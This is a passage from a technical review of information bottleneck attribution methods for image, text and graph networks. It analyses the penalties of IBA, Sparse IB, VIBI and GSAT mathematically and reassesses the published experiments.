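For a given image, R is a fixed number, so Z is Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The KL divergence from a Gaussian with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁ to one with mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂ is

log(s₂/s₁) + [s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²]/(2s₂²) − 1/2.

Here the means differ by λ(R − μ), and the ratio of the standard deviations is 1 − λ. Let z be the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, (R − μ)/σ. The cost in nats is then

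−log(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1]/2.

The table compares this cost, converted to bits, with an L1 penalty on the same mask value.

| Mask value λ | L1 penalty | Bits, z = 0 | Bits, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.92 | 8.75 |

An L1 penalty is the same for typical and unusual activations, whereas IBA penalises unusual ones more because they are less likely under the reference distribution and so reveal more when let through. IBA's penalty also grows without limit as λ approaches 1, so adding a little noise always improves the objective, even for the activations that matter most.

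The heatmap shows this information penalty, not the mask, so two activations with the same mask value of 0.5 can differ in brightness by a factor of more than two. An activation the classifier needs may look faint because its value is close to average.

The penalty does share L1's failure to account for repetition. The reference distribution treats all activations as independent, and Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption generally fails and inflates the estimate. Suppose two Gaussian activations are always equal and both have a mask value of 0.5. The two noisy copies together carry 0.79 bits about the shared value, but the penalty for the pair averages 1.28 bits.

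### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues present the method's main advantage as a guarantee that the network does not need a region that scores zero. The penalty is an upper bound on the information, so if the penalty is zero, the information must be zero too. A zero penalty at a location requires λ = 0, which means the later layers receive only noise from there. If the network still makes the same prediction, that prediction does not depend on the original values at that location.

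A sigmoid produces the mask values, so they never reach exactly zero. Because of the noise, this matters less than it did for the size penalties. At a mask value of 0.01, the 512 channels at a location typically account for only about 0.1 bits in total.

IBA's guarantee is limited, however, because the network may still use a zero-scored region when there is no noise, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples is a heatmap that highlights the tracks instead of the train in a photograph of a locomotive. They object that earlier methods can't guarantee that the network ignored the locomotive, but IBA can't either. If the tracks are enough for the right answer, the optimisation may replace the locomotive with noise, even though the network uses both in the unaltered photograph. Schulz and colleagues also acknowledge that IBA may discard some of the evidence when a picture contains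 several copies of an object. In DeYoung and colleagues' terms, the highlighted regions are sufficient but may not be comprehensive.

The guarantee also applies to locations in a hidden layer, which are not the same as regions of the image. In the ResNet-50 layer that Schulz and colleagues used, each activation depends on a patch about 90 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image. A location with a score of zero can therefore lie over pixels that still influence the prediction through neighbouring activations.

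*Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features* shows that IBA can leave out relevant regions, and introduces a variant, Inverse IBA, that looks for the smallest set of activations whose removal destroys the prediction. On a lung X-ray that doctors had scored region by region for severity, IBA highlighted two of the most severe regions, while Inverse IBA highlighted all of the most severe regions and one mild one. Deleting what Inverse IBA highlighted also changed the classifier's output more than deleting what IBA highlighted. But on a set of images covering eight conditions, Inverse IBA overlapped less with the boxes doctors had drawn, averaging 0.088 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.114 for IBA. Another variant, which keeps only the regions that IBA highlights at several layers, averaged 0.189.

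Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, saw a similar pattern in lung scans of Covid-19 patients. Four physicians compared IBA with Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method, on 30 scans and preferred IBA in most cases. But IBA tended to underestimate the diseased area, which Demir and colleagues attributed to the pressure to minimise information. A map of the smallest sufficient region is therefore unsuitable for a doctor who wants to see every lesion.

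### What the bits mean for a single image

Mutual information and its upper bound are both averages over all inputs, but the heatmap shows the values for a single image before averaging. A score of 2 bits for a region therefore measures how far the noisy activations for this image are from what the reference distribution predicts, and is not an upper limit on how much the region contributed. Only a score of zero keeps its meaning without the average, because it shows that the later layers received pure noise from that region for this image.

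The bits also don't measure information about the label. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, but in ResNet-50 with β = 10/k, the average was 0.098 bits per activation, or roughly 39,000 bits for the whole layer. Most of this total is detail about the activations that is irrelevant to the class, or redundant information that the bound counts several times.

Schulz and colleagues argue that having a unit allows comparisons between images and between models. Such comparisons require a reliable scale, but theirs has a discrepancy. At the starting mask value of 0.993, the formula gives an average of about 5 nats (7.2 bits) per activation, but they report 2.5. If the values were off by a constant factor, the same regions would still look brightest, but any comparison with bits from another method would be affected.

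Another complication is that the optimisation uses the label. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the test images correctly without noise and 98.4% with the finished masks. Schulz and colleagues attribute the rise to the masks removing evidence against the correct class. But the mask must have corrected the network's answer for many images, and for those the heatmap shows what could have supported the correct label, not why the network gave its original answer. Using the network's own prediction as the target avoids this. The Readout network doesn't receive the label, and its masks reduced accuracy to 66.0%.

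### The 2020 experiments

One test measured whether the heatmaps pick out the object named by the label. It used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a box drawn around the object covered less than a third of the picture. If a box contained n pixels, the score was the share of the heatmap's n brightest pixels that fell inside it. IBA scored 0.620 on ResNet-50, against 0.468 for the best other method and 0.167 for a random map. On VGG-16, an older network, it scored 0.593 against 0.441. These are large margins, but the test measures how plausible a heatmap looks, and a faithful heatmap would score low if the network relied on the tracks.

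The degradation test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. It replaces square tiles of the image with a constant colour, starting with the brightest tiles in one run and the faintest in another, and tracks the probability of the correct class. The score is the area between the two curves. On ResNet-50 with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, IBA scored 0.572, against 0.565 for GuidedGrad-CAM, an extension of Grad-CAM. With tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, GuidedGrad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 0.577 against 0.571. On VGG-16, IBA led by 0.027 with the smaller tiles and 0.009 with the larger ones. Even these narrow leads may overstate IBA's advantage, because Schulz and colleagues chose its settings by searching for the best degradation score and ran the other methods with the settings their inventors suggested.

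A heatmap that explains a network should change when random numbers replace the network's weights, and IBA's heatmaps did. Randomising just the final layer reduced the similarity between the old and new IBA heatmaps by about 0.4, on a scale where identical images score 1. Two of the other methods, Guided Backpropagation and LRP, still gave heatmaps similar to the originals after much of the network was randomised.

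None of the comparisons included a mask trained with a size penalty. The other methods used gradients, modified versions of gradients, or the effect of covering one patch at a time. Unlike all of them, IBA optimises a mask for each image and penalises information. The experiments can't separate the effects of these two differences, so they don't show that penalising information works better than penalising size.

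### Getting down to the pixels

A sharper heatmap needs a finer grid, and the earliest layers have the finest grids. But IBA works poorly in those layers. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a photograph of a broom. As the bottleneck moved towards the first layer of VGG-16, the highlight on the broom faded and irrelevant areas were highlighted more. The Gaussian reference distribution fits early layers badly, so the bound overestimates the information by more than in later layers, and the optimisation removes features that the network needs.

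Their solution, InputIBA, begins with ordinary IBA at a deep layer. It then searches for a mask on the pixels that reproduces the same distribution of deep activations once the noisy image has passed through the first part of the network. A separate network learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the search continues until it can't. Call the resulting value for a pixel g. InputIBA builds g into the reference distribution for a final mask on the image, which gives the following cost for a pixel with mask value λ:

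log[(1 − gλ)/(1 − λ)] + [(1 − λ)² + z²λ²(1 − g)²]/[2(1 − gλ)²] − 1/2.

When g is 0, this penalty equals IBA's. When g is 1, the penalty is zero for every mask value below 1, so the pixels that the deep layer depended on are not penalized and the rest receive the full penalty. Because the reference distribution now depends on the image, the penalty is no longer an upper bound on the information that gets through, and a pixel with no penalty may be essential. InputIBA's heatmaps therefore show mask values instead of bits. They are sharper than IBA's but slower to compute, taking 24 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card.

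Zhang and colleagues also made a comparison that was missing in 2020, testing the bottleneck methods against Extremal Perturbations, which optimises a smooth pixel mask while limiting its area rather than its information. On a test of how tightly the heat fits the object's box, InputIBA scored 0.476, Extremal Perturbations 0.421, IBA 0.356 and Grad-CAM 0.283. IBA's coarse grid lowered its score. Zhang and colleagues also removed the highlighted pixels from a whole dataset and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell slightly more with Extremal Perturbations and Grad-CAM than with either bottleneck method. Blurring InputIBA's heatmaps closed the gap, so the difference probably came from smoothness. These results give little reason to think that the information penalty itself improves heatmaps.

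Choosing which layer to put the bottleneck in is still difficult. CoIBA (Hong et al., 2025), designed for vision transformers, places bottlenecks in several layers at once and shares one mask among them, so that evidence missing from one layer can come from another.

### Text

Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens, with a list of activations for each, and IBA needs little change to work on them. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied it to BERT, a language model with 12 layers, by placing the bottleneck after layer 9 and adding up the costs for each token. (Researchers have since used the same noise to find the components of a language model that perform a task.)

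Jiang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measuring how far the probability of the target class fell. On film reviews it fell by 0.229 with IBA, against 0.090 with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. IBA also led on three of the other four test sets. On news articles it came last of the three methods, with a drop of 0.029 against 0.036 for Integrated Gradients, although they say in their summary that IBA did better in every case.

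On film reviews, the scores worked best with the bottleneck after layers 1, 8 or 9. At layer 1, each position still mostly represents its own word. By layer 9, attention has mixed information between positions, so a high score for the position of "great" may reflect the words around it. The deletion test partly addresses this concern because it removes the actual words and runs the original model.

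InputIBA handles text differently, by scoring the input words themselves. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. On their example review, IBA gave high scores to every word.

### Images with captions

CLIP is a model that places images and captions in a shared space, where matching pairs lie close together. It has no labels, so IBA's cross-entropy term can't be computed. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) replaces that term with the similarity between the noisy image and the caption. The method, M2IB, keeps the parts of the image that match the caption and, in a separate run, the parts of the caption that match the image.

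M2IB also simplifies the noise. The reference distribution is a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of the activations, and the user tunes the standard deviation of the noise. If that is 0.5, an activation replaced entirely by noise is still assigned 0.46 bits of information, so a value of zero no longer marks the parts that the model can do without.

On chest X-rays, M2IB's highlights overlapped the boxes around the findings by 22.6%, compared with 21.7% for the next best method. On photographs, it sometimes highlighted only part of an object, such as a section of a bridge. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP itself relies on a few patterns, and they note that a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area. They warn that different settings produce different heatmaps.

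In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) criticize the bottleneck approach for this sensitivity. They also object that the random noise can change the explanation from one run to the next. And because a KL divergence is never negative, the heatmap can't mark evidence against a match. In their example, M2IB highlights a cat's face when the caption is about a dog.

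To remove the randomness, Zhu and colleagues let the noise shrink to zero. Their method, Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB), multiplies all the activations in a layer by a single number that rises from 0 to 1, and credits each activation with its share of the change in similarity. The credit can be negative, and there is no β to choose. But without noise, scaling the activations down removes no information, so NIB no longer has a bottleneck. In their own formula, the bound on the information grows without limit as the noise shrinks. NIB is essentially Integrated Gradients applied to a hidden layer.

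Murphy and Shrestha (2026) show in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* that a noise-based method can produce signed scores. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts from pure noise, gradually concentrates the noise around the real image, and adds up each pixel's contribution to the change in the average prediction. They cite IBA as related work but leave it out of their comparison of eight methods on ResNet-50, so that comparison doesn't indicate how IBA would rank today on the task Schulz and colleagues designed it for.

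In recent tests, the ranking of its descendants NIB and M2IB depends on what is measured. When Zhu and colleagues kept only the highlighted parts of images from the web, the match with the caption fell by 0.94 with NIB and 1.12 with M2IB, so NIB did better. In a November 2026 test of how well the highlights overlap with the object a caption describes, *TIB* reports 14.2% for M2IB, 12.0% for NIB and 8.9% for Grad-CAM. The paper's own method, also called TIB, scored 16.3%.

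M2IB's objective rewards whatever raises the similarity between image and caption, so M2IB highlights part of the picture even when nothing in it matches the caption. TIB addresses this by estimating how unreliable each image-caption pair is. For unreliable pairs, it adds more noise and gives less weight to the similarity. With deliberately altered captions, the overlap fell to 8.7% for M2IB, 7.1% for NIB and 11.8% for TIB.

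## Choosing sentences from a text

People can judge whole sentences more easily than scores for single tokens. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues introduced Sparse IB, a built-in method that selects sentences and penalises the selection with a KL divergence. They also trained the same networks with size penalties, a comparison that the 2020 experiments on images did not include.

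### From keep probabilities to a penalty

Sparse IB uses one copy of BERT as the selector and another as the predictor. The selector processes the whole text, up to 512 tokens, and computes each sentence's keep probability p from its representations of the sentence's first and last tokens. During training, the selector samples a mask with the relaxed on/off choice, at a fixed temperature of 0.7. The predictor applies this mask in every attention layer, so a removed sentence can't influence the kept ones. If the task includes a question or a claim, the predictor always receives it in full.

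The loss for one text is

−log q(y | m ⊙ x) + β Σ KL(p‖r),

where the sum runs over the sentences, r is the reference rate, and

KL(p‖r) = p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − r)].

With r = 0.2, the penalty for a sentence is zero when its keep probability is also 0.2. The penalty rises to 0.32 bits at a keep probability of 0.5, 1.65 bits at 0.9 and 2.32 bits at 1. It is also 0.32 bits at a keep probability of 0, where the sentence is always removed. The penalty therefore pushes each keep probability towards r from both sides, whereas an L0 penalty only pushes it down.

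Paranjape and colleagues suggest setting r to the share of the text that human annotators mark as evidence, or tuning it if that share is unknown. They used 0.4 for film reviews and 0.2 or 0.25 for their other datasets. At test time, Sparse IB ranks the sentences by keep probability instead of sampling, and keeps the top share r, so it removes the same proportion of sentences from every text.

### The missing charge for content

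The information bottleneck penalises information about the input, but because of a step in the derivation, nothing in this loss depends on what the sentences contain.

For one sentence x, either the sentence itself gets through, with probability p, or a blank does. The reference distribution can't depend on the input, so it has to cover every sentence that might have appeared. It gives the blank a probability of 1 − r and divides the remaining r among all possible sentences according to how common they are. The particular sentence x therefore gets r P(x), where P(x) is its probability in the data. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

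(1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − r)] + p log[p/(r P(x))] = KL(p‖r) + p × [−log P(x)].

The last factor, −log P(x), is the sentence's surprisal, which is higher for less predictable sentences. The full penalty for a sentence is therefore the penalty in the loss plus the sentence's keep probability times its surprisal.

Paranjape and colleagues drop the second term because they treat its average as constant. This assumes that keep probability and surprisal are uncorrelated, so that the average of their product is the product of their averages, and that the average keep probability equals r. The term's average is then r times the entropy of the sentences, which training can't change.

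Suppose the selector keeps each of two sentences with probability 0.9, and their surprisals are 5 and 20 bits. With a reference rate of r = 0.2, the Sparse IB penalty is 1.65 bits for each sentence. The omitted terms are 4.5 and 18 bits, so the full penalties would be 6.15 and 19.65 bits. The term that remains in the loss cannot exceed 2.32 bits per sentence at this reference rate, so the omitted term is larger for any sentence with substantial surprisal that the selector is likely to keep.

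The assumption of no correlation is also hard to justify, because it concerns the selector that training produces. A selector trained on the full cost would have a reason to prefer predictable sentences, and that preference would itself be a correlation. Even without the extra cost, long sentences tend to have both a higher surprisal and more room for evidence. (Restoring the term would still not account for repetition, since each sentence has its own separate surprisal. A sentence that appears twice would cost twice as much.)

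Computing a penalty that depends on content is feasible. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) describes a method for shortening the reasoning that language models write before they answer. The method penalizes each token by an amount that depends on the predictions of a second language model. Using a second model with 7 billion parameters slowed the generation of training text by less than 6%. If the second model is too weak, its predictions become nearly uniform and the penalty becomes a plain length penalty.

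### When the mask keeps everything

Without the surprisal term, the penalty is an upper bound on I(X;M), the information that the mask M carries about the text, and not on the information in the sentences that the mask lets through. Paranjape and colleagues note that a mask that always consists of ones carries no information about the text, yet lets the whole text through.

Their solution is to keep r below 0.5. At r = 0.2, a mask of all ones incurs a penalty of 2.32 bits per sentence, which discourages it. At r = 0.99, the penalty would be about 0.01 bits. (Some graph methods deliberately use rates above 0.5.) Short explanations therefore result from the chosen reference rate, not from limiting the information in the mask.

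An experiment in which training also chose r confirms this. Sparse IB kept 98% of the sentences in the film reviews and 96% in FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia passages. Paranjape and colleagues then restored the omitted term as r × H, where H is the entropy of the text. They treated H as a constant and tuned it by hand instead of estimating it. The shares fell to 45% and 14%, fairly close to the 40% and 20% they had chosen by tuning r directly. So the omitted term helps keep explanations short. In this form, however, it is a penalty on r with an adjustable weight, and it is still the same for a surprising sentence as for a predictable one.

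### The comparison with L0 penalties

Paranjape and colleagues compared Sparse IB with two size penalties. Sparse Norm adds λ times the L0 norm of the mask to the prediction loss. Sparse Norm-C penalizes only the amount by which the selection exceeds the target r, much like the budget Luo and colleagues suggested for graphs. All the methods used BERT and kept the top fraction r of sentences at test time.

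The tests covered five tasks from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER collection: film reviews, FEVER, MultiRC (reading comprehension), BoolQ (yes/no questions) and Evidence Inference (whether a medical trial reports an increase, a decrease or no change). The task for the sixth dataset, BeerAdvocate, is to predict the rating a reviewer gave a beer's appearance. The table shows averages over five random seeds. Task scores are classification F1, except for BeerAdvocate, which uses squared error, so lower is better. Agreement is a token-level F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected tokens that people marked) and recall (the share of marked tokens that the method selected).

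| Dataset | Task: Norm | Task: Norm-C | Task: Sparse IB | Agreement: Norm | Agreement: Norm-C | Agreement: Sparse IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| MultiRC | 59.7 | 61.7 | 62.1 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 24.9 |
| Film reviews | 78.6 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 27.5 |
| BoolQ | 62.5 | 63.7 | 65.2 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 12.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 38.9 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
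| BeerAdvocate | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 28.6 | 49.3 | 53.1 |

Sparse IB did best in every column pair, and this consistency is the strongest evidence in its favour. It also beat Sparse Norm-C on the two datasets where Paranjape and colleagues had both methods select single words instead of sentences. The tuning seems fair too, since they fixed β at 1 and tuned r for Sparse IB, and tuned λ for the size penalties. But they tuned for agreement with human annotations, so the results depend on some annotations even though the training doesn't. For BeerAdvocate they tuned on the test set because only that part has annotations.

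Many of the gains are small. The paper reports relative improvements in agreement of 5% to 80% over Sparse Norm-C, but its own figures give a range of about 1% to 35%. Scores varied by up to 0.5 points between graphics cards, more than the 0.4-point gain in task score on MultiRC. Another experiment replaced the on/off distribution behind the mask with the Kumaraswamy distribution, which is continuous but can put most of its weight near 0 and 1. With this change, Sparse Norm-C slightly exceeded the task scores of the standard Sparse IB on both film reviews and FEVER, so the choice of distribution mattered about as much as the choice of penalty.

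All three methods agree only weakly with people's choices on the film reviews. Selecting the whole text scores 35.1, which implies that people marked roughly 21% of the tokens. A random 40% of the text would score about 28, so Sparse IB's 27.5 is no better than chance, and both size penalties scored lower. On FEVER, the same calculation gives about 20 for a random selection, far below Sparse IB's 42.7.

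Direct supervision affected results on FEVER much more than the choice of penalty did. When Paranjape and colleagues trained the selector on human annotations for a quarter of the examples, agreement rose from 42.7 to 63.9 and the task score from 84.7 to 88.8, close to the 89.5 scored by a model given the full text. This training replaces the information penalty with a loss for matching the annotations.

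The explanations also help diagnose errors. One negative review of a film sequel praises the first film at length before turning to the sequel. The predictor labelled the review positive, and the selected sentences included the praise for the first film.

### Why Sparse IB did better

During training, the methods kept different amounts of text. Paranjape and colleagues measured this by sampling masks from each trained selector.

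| Dataset | Target share | Norm-C share | Sparse IB share | Norm-C variance | Sparse IB variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| MultiRC | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.14 | 1.67 |
| Film reviews | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 2.90 | 3.02 |
| BoolQ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 1.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 1.61 |

On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, Sparse IB kept 22% of the sentences, but Sparse Norm-C kept only 4%. This is because Sparse IB's KL penalty raises the probability of keeping a sentence when it falls below the target, while Sparse Norm-C's penalty has no effect there.

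Paranjape and colleagues hypothesise that Sparse IB did better because the KL penalty lets the selector adapt to each text, while a norm penalty encourages selections of the same length for every text. As evidence, they cite the higher variance in the number of sentences that Sparse IB kept. But Sparse IB also kept more sentences on average, and variance tends to rise with the average. On BoolQ, it kept 5.5 times as many sentences as Sparse Norm-C, with 2.3 times the variance. FEVER was the only dataset where the variance rose by a larger factor than the average.

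The mathematics partly supports their hypothesis at best. For two texts of ten sentences each, with r = 0.2 and keep probabilities of 0 or 1, the total KL penalty is the same whether one sentence is kept from one text and three from the other, or two from each. The plain L0 norm is also the same in both cases, so it doesn't encourage uniform length. Sparse Norm-C does, because it penalises the text with three kept sentences for exceeding the limit of two.

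A simpler possibility is a mismatch between training and testing. On BoolQ, the Sparse Norm-C predictor was trained on about 4% of the sentences but made its predictions from 20% of them at test time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the largest gain in task score among the ERASER tasks was on film reviews, where both methods came close to the target.

The experiments didn't compare Sparse IB with a size penalty that discourages keeping too little as well as too much, so they don't show whether Sparse IB would still be more accurate. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses such a penalty, based on the squared difference between the number of parts kept and a target number. With a target of about 10% of the tokens in film reviews, its models kept between 9.7% and 10.3%, so precise control of length doesn't require an information penalty.

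### An information penalty for post-hoc explanations

VIBI, a method by Bang and colleagues, allows a cleaner test because it shares L2X's design, including the fixed number of selected parts, k, and the second network that imitates the model. The parts may be words, groups of words, sentences or image patches. VIBI adds to the loss β times the KL divergence between the selection probabilities and a reference distribution, so L2X is the special case in which β is 0.

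The derivation has the same gap as Sparse IB's. Bang and colleagues bound the information in the kept parts by the information in the choice of parts plus a constant, C. But the information in the contents depends on which parts the selector keeps. If C is large enough to cover every possible selection, the inequality holds, but the bound is too loose to limit the information in the contents.

Since k is fixed, the penalty can't shorten the explanation either. *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining(XCR)* (2022) describes its effect as raising the entropy of the selection probabilities, which is exactly right when the reference distribution is uniform. In that case, if the selector has to choose one of four clauses, the penalty is 2 bits for a certain choice, 1 bit for an even split between two clauses, and zero for a random choice. The penalty doesn't depend on the words in the clauses,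 so it can't directly favour "great, thought provoking" over "great, great", an example from Bang and colleagues.

In the experiments, VIBI imitated the model better than L2X mainly when the second network received only the top k parts. The two methods did about equally well with the soft masks used in training, which let through small amounts of everything else. With hard masks on handwritten digits, keeping four patches of 4 by 4 pixels, VIBI matched the model's label 77.5% of the time and L2X 65.0%. On film reviews, VIBI led by 65.7% to 63.8% with five words, but L2X led by 69.4% to 66.0% with three groups of five words.

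The gain on digits may occur because a more random selection exposes the second network to more varied combinations of patches, so it depends less on information that leaks through the soft mask. The results are also unstable. Going from four patches to six lowered VIBI's score from 77.5% to 70.1% and L2X's from 65.0% to 51.1%, although extra patches should help. Bang and colleagues report the best of three runs, and their confidence intervals of about one percentage point are too narrow to explain these drops.

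Crowd workers also tried to infer the model's verdict on a film review from five selected words. They chose between positive, negative and neutral, and their answers matched the model's 44.7% of the time when VIBI selected the words and 35.6% when L2X did. Guessing would give about 33%, so people could infer little from the five words with either method. On images of digits, graduate students rated VIBI's patches at 3.5 out of 5 and L2X's at 1.9, but a simple gradient-based method scored 3.4.

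### Later tests of text selections

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, retrained Sparse IB and compared it with SPECTRA, which selects a fixed share of the text without random sampling. Sparse IB had higher task scores on all three datasets where the methods selected sentences. On FEVER, one of the three, it scored 87.8 against SPECTRA's 84.0, and its agreement with human annotations was 36.9 against 26.9. SPECTRA had slightly higher task scores on the two datasets where the methods selected tokens. These results support using Sparse IB to select sentences, but they don't isolate the effect of its penalty, because Sparse IB also uses random masks and SPECTRA doesn't.

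Their main aim was to test whether selection protects a model from misleading text. When they added a misleading sentence to each FEVER passage, Sparse IB's accuracy fell by 5.2 points, compared with 12.8 for a model that received the full text. But on hotel reviews labelled for cleanliness, Sparse IB lost about 35 points, compared with 20 for the full-text model. The sentences added to the reviews described the cleanliness of something irrelevant, such as a car. The selector kept the words "dirty" and "clean" 98.5% of the time, so a selection can leave out most of the text and still include the words that mislead the model.

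In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) later achieved better agreement on the ERASER film reviews without an information penalty. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and reached an agreement of 36.4, against the published 27.5 for Sparse IB, with the same task score of 84.0. The comparison is uneven because they selected tokens instead of sentences and used a second predictor to help train the selector, but it shows that a fixed budget can do well without a KL penalty.

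Their model's accuracy on this dataset also varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points over five seeds. Sparse IB beat Sparse Norm-C by 2.2 points on the same reviews. If those methods' scores varied as much, five seeds would be too few to establish that Sparse IB is better.

Storek and colleagues then replaced some of the less important selected words with random ones during training. Agreement rose to 38.6 and accuracy to 85.7. This adds noise without penalising information, so part of the gain from information bottleneck methods may come from the noise alone. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, measured the effect of noise directly in a post-hoc method with a size penalty. On film reviews, removing the noise lowered agreement from 0.473 to 0.454, and removing the size penalty lowered it to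 0.349. They did not compare their method with models that learn to select text during training, such as Sparse IB.

### Doubts about maximising mutual information

Sparse IB and most of its competitors share the first half of the bottleneck objective, which rewards a selection for being informative about the label. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reward gives too little guidance once the selector has found part of the evidence. If a restaurant review contains "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much", either one is enough to predict a positive label. Adding the other barely improves the prediction, so the selector gains little reward for including it.

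Liu and colleagues measured this effect by giving a trained predictor the words that people had marked in beer reviews and replacing some of them with other words from the same review. Accuracy improved quickly as the share of marked words rose to about 60%, and more slowly after that, but the length (L2 norm) of the predictor's internal representation kept growing. They therefore trained the selector to maximise this length instead of accuracy. They still trained the predictor on the labels, and a size penalty kept the selections at about 15% of the text.

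Agreement with human annotations improved on all four text datasets, for example from 66.5 to 72.7 on the appearance of beers and from 35.6 to 39.8 on the cleanliness of hotels. Combining the new objective with the old mutual information objective worked better still, at 75.2 and 40.4, so the old objective was useful but incomplete. Liu and colleagues did not include Sparse IB in these tests.

Whether diminishing returns are a flaw depends on what the explanation is for. An information bottleneck is supposed to leave out a second statement that adds nothing to the first, whereas a person marking evidence is more likely to mark both. Measuring agreement with human annotations therefore favours methods designed to find all the evidence.

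Dai and Goebel reject agreement with human annotations as an objective measure. For example, a model might predict cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report because of a bias in its training data. An explanation that selects the hospital's name would agree poorly with a doctor's annotations, but it would correctly show that the prediction is unreliable. Dai and Goebel prefer to measure accuracy at a fixed length. Their largest model was 91.2% accurate on film reviews when it used about 10% of the tokens, compared with 91.4% when it used the full text. They acknowledge that this measure also has a weakness, because the selector and predictor may develop a private code in which the choice of words conveys the label even if the words themselves don't.

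## Random edge removal in graph networks

Sparse IB keeps its selections short by using a reference rate below 0.5. Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), Miao and colleagues' built-in method, applies the same KL penalty to the edges of a graph but usually sets the reference rate to 0.7. At that rate most edges in every graph survive, so the explanation consists only of those that the network has learned to keep almost every time.

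### From keep probabilities to an explanation

GSAT's selector and predictor share one graph network, except for the last layers. The network first runs on the whole graph to compute a representation of each node. For each edge, a few more layers take the representations of the two nodes it joins and output the probability p of keeping that edge. GSAT then draws a random mask from these probabilities, applies it to the edges, and runs the network again to make the prediction. Unlike IB-subgraph, GSAT starts the second run from the original node features.

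The loss for one graph is

−log q(y|G_S) + β Σ KL(p‖r),

where G_S is the graph after random removal, the sum runs over the edges, and KL(p‖r) is the same formula as in Sparse IB. Miao and colleagues set β to 1 divided by the number of edges, without tuning it, so the penalty is an average per edge. The final reference rate r was 0.5 on two datasets and 0.7 on the others. Training starts with r at 0.9 and lowers it by 0.1 every ten passes through the data until it reaches the final value.

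The KL term pulls every keep probability towards r, while the prediction loss raises it for the edges the predictor needs. Suppose the label depends on a "house", a pattern of five nodes and six edges. If each edge has a keep probability of 0.7, all six survive only 12% of the time, and a predictor that needs the complete house often fails. At 0.95, all six survive 74% of the time. The keep probabilities of the needed edges therefore move towards 1, while the others stay near 0.7. To get an explanation, the user ranks the edges by keep probability and chooses how many to take from the top, because GSAT has no rule for the number.

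For molecules and large graphs, GSAT assigns keep probabilities to nodes and keeps an edge only if it keeps both of its nodes. If two nodes each have a keep probability of 0.7, GSAT keeps the edge between them 49% of the time.

### The penalty at a reference rate of 0.7

The table gives the penalty for one edge at several keep probabilities.

| Keep probability | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
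| Penalty in bits | 1.74 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Always dropping an edge adds more than three times as much to GSAT's loss as always keeping it, so the loss does not favor deleting irrelevant edges. In a graph with 30 edges, always keeping the six needed edges, those of the house, adds only 0.07 nats, whereas guessing between two equally common labels adds 0.69.

When the penalty is zero, 70% of the edges still remain on average, or 14 of the 20 bonds in a small molecule. Those edges carry information. Suppose that half the graphs in a dataset have an edge in position A, the other half have it in position B, and they are otherwise identical. With a keep probability of 0.7, the edge survives 70% of the time and reveals the type of graph whenever it does, so 0.7 bits get through while the penalty is still zero.

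The full KL divergence is still an upper bound on the information, but it includes a constant that the loss leaves out because it doesn't affect training. The reference distribution can't depend on the graph, so Miao and colleagues define it by linking every pair of nodes with probability r, including pairs that have no edge in the real graph. At r = 0.7, each pair without an edge adds 1.74 bits to the divergence, whatever the selector does. A molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds has 170 such pairs, which add about 295 bits. The full bound is therefore about 295 bits when the penalty in the loss is zero.

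GSAT doesn't penalize the information in node features. The mask applies only to the edges, so a predictor that received a molecule with every bond removed could still count its nitrogen atoms. Since the features always get through, a penalty on them would be another constant, and leaving it out doesn't affect training. But it does mean that GSAT has no guarantee like IBA's for regions that score zero.

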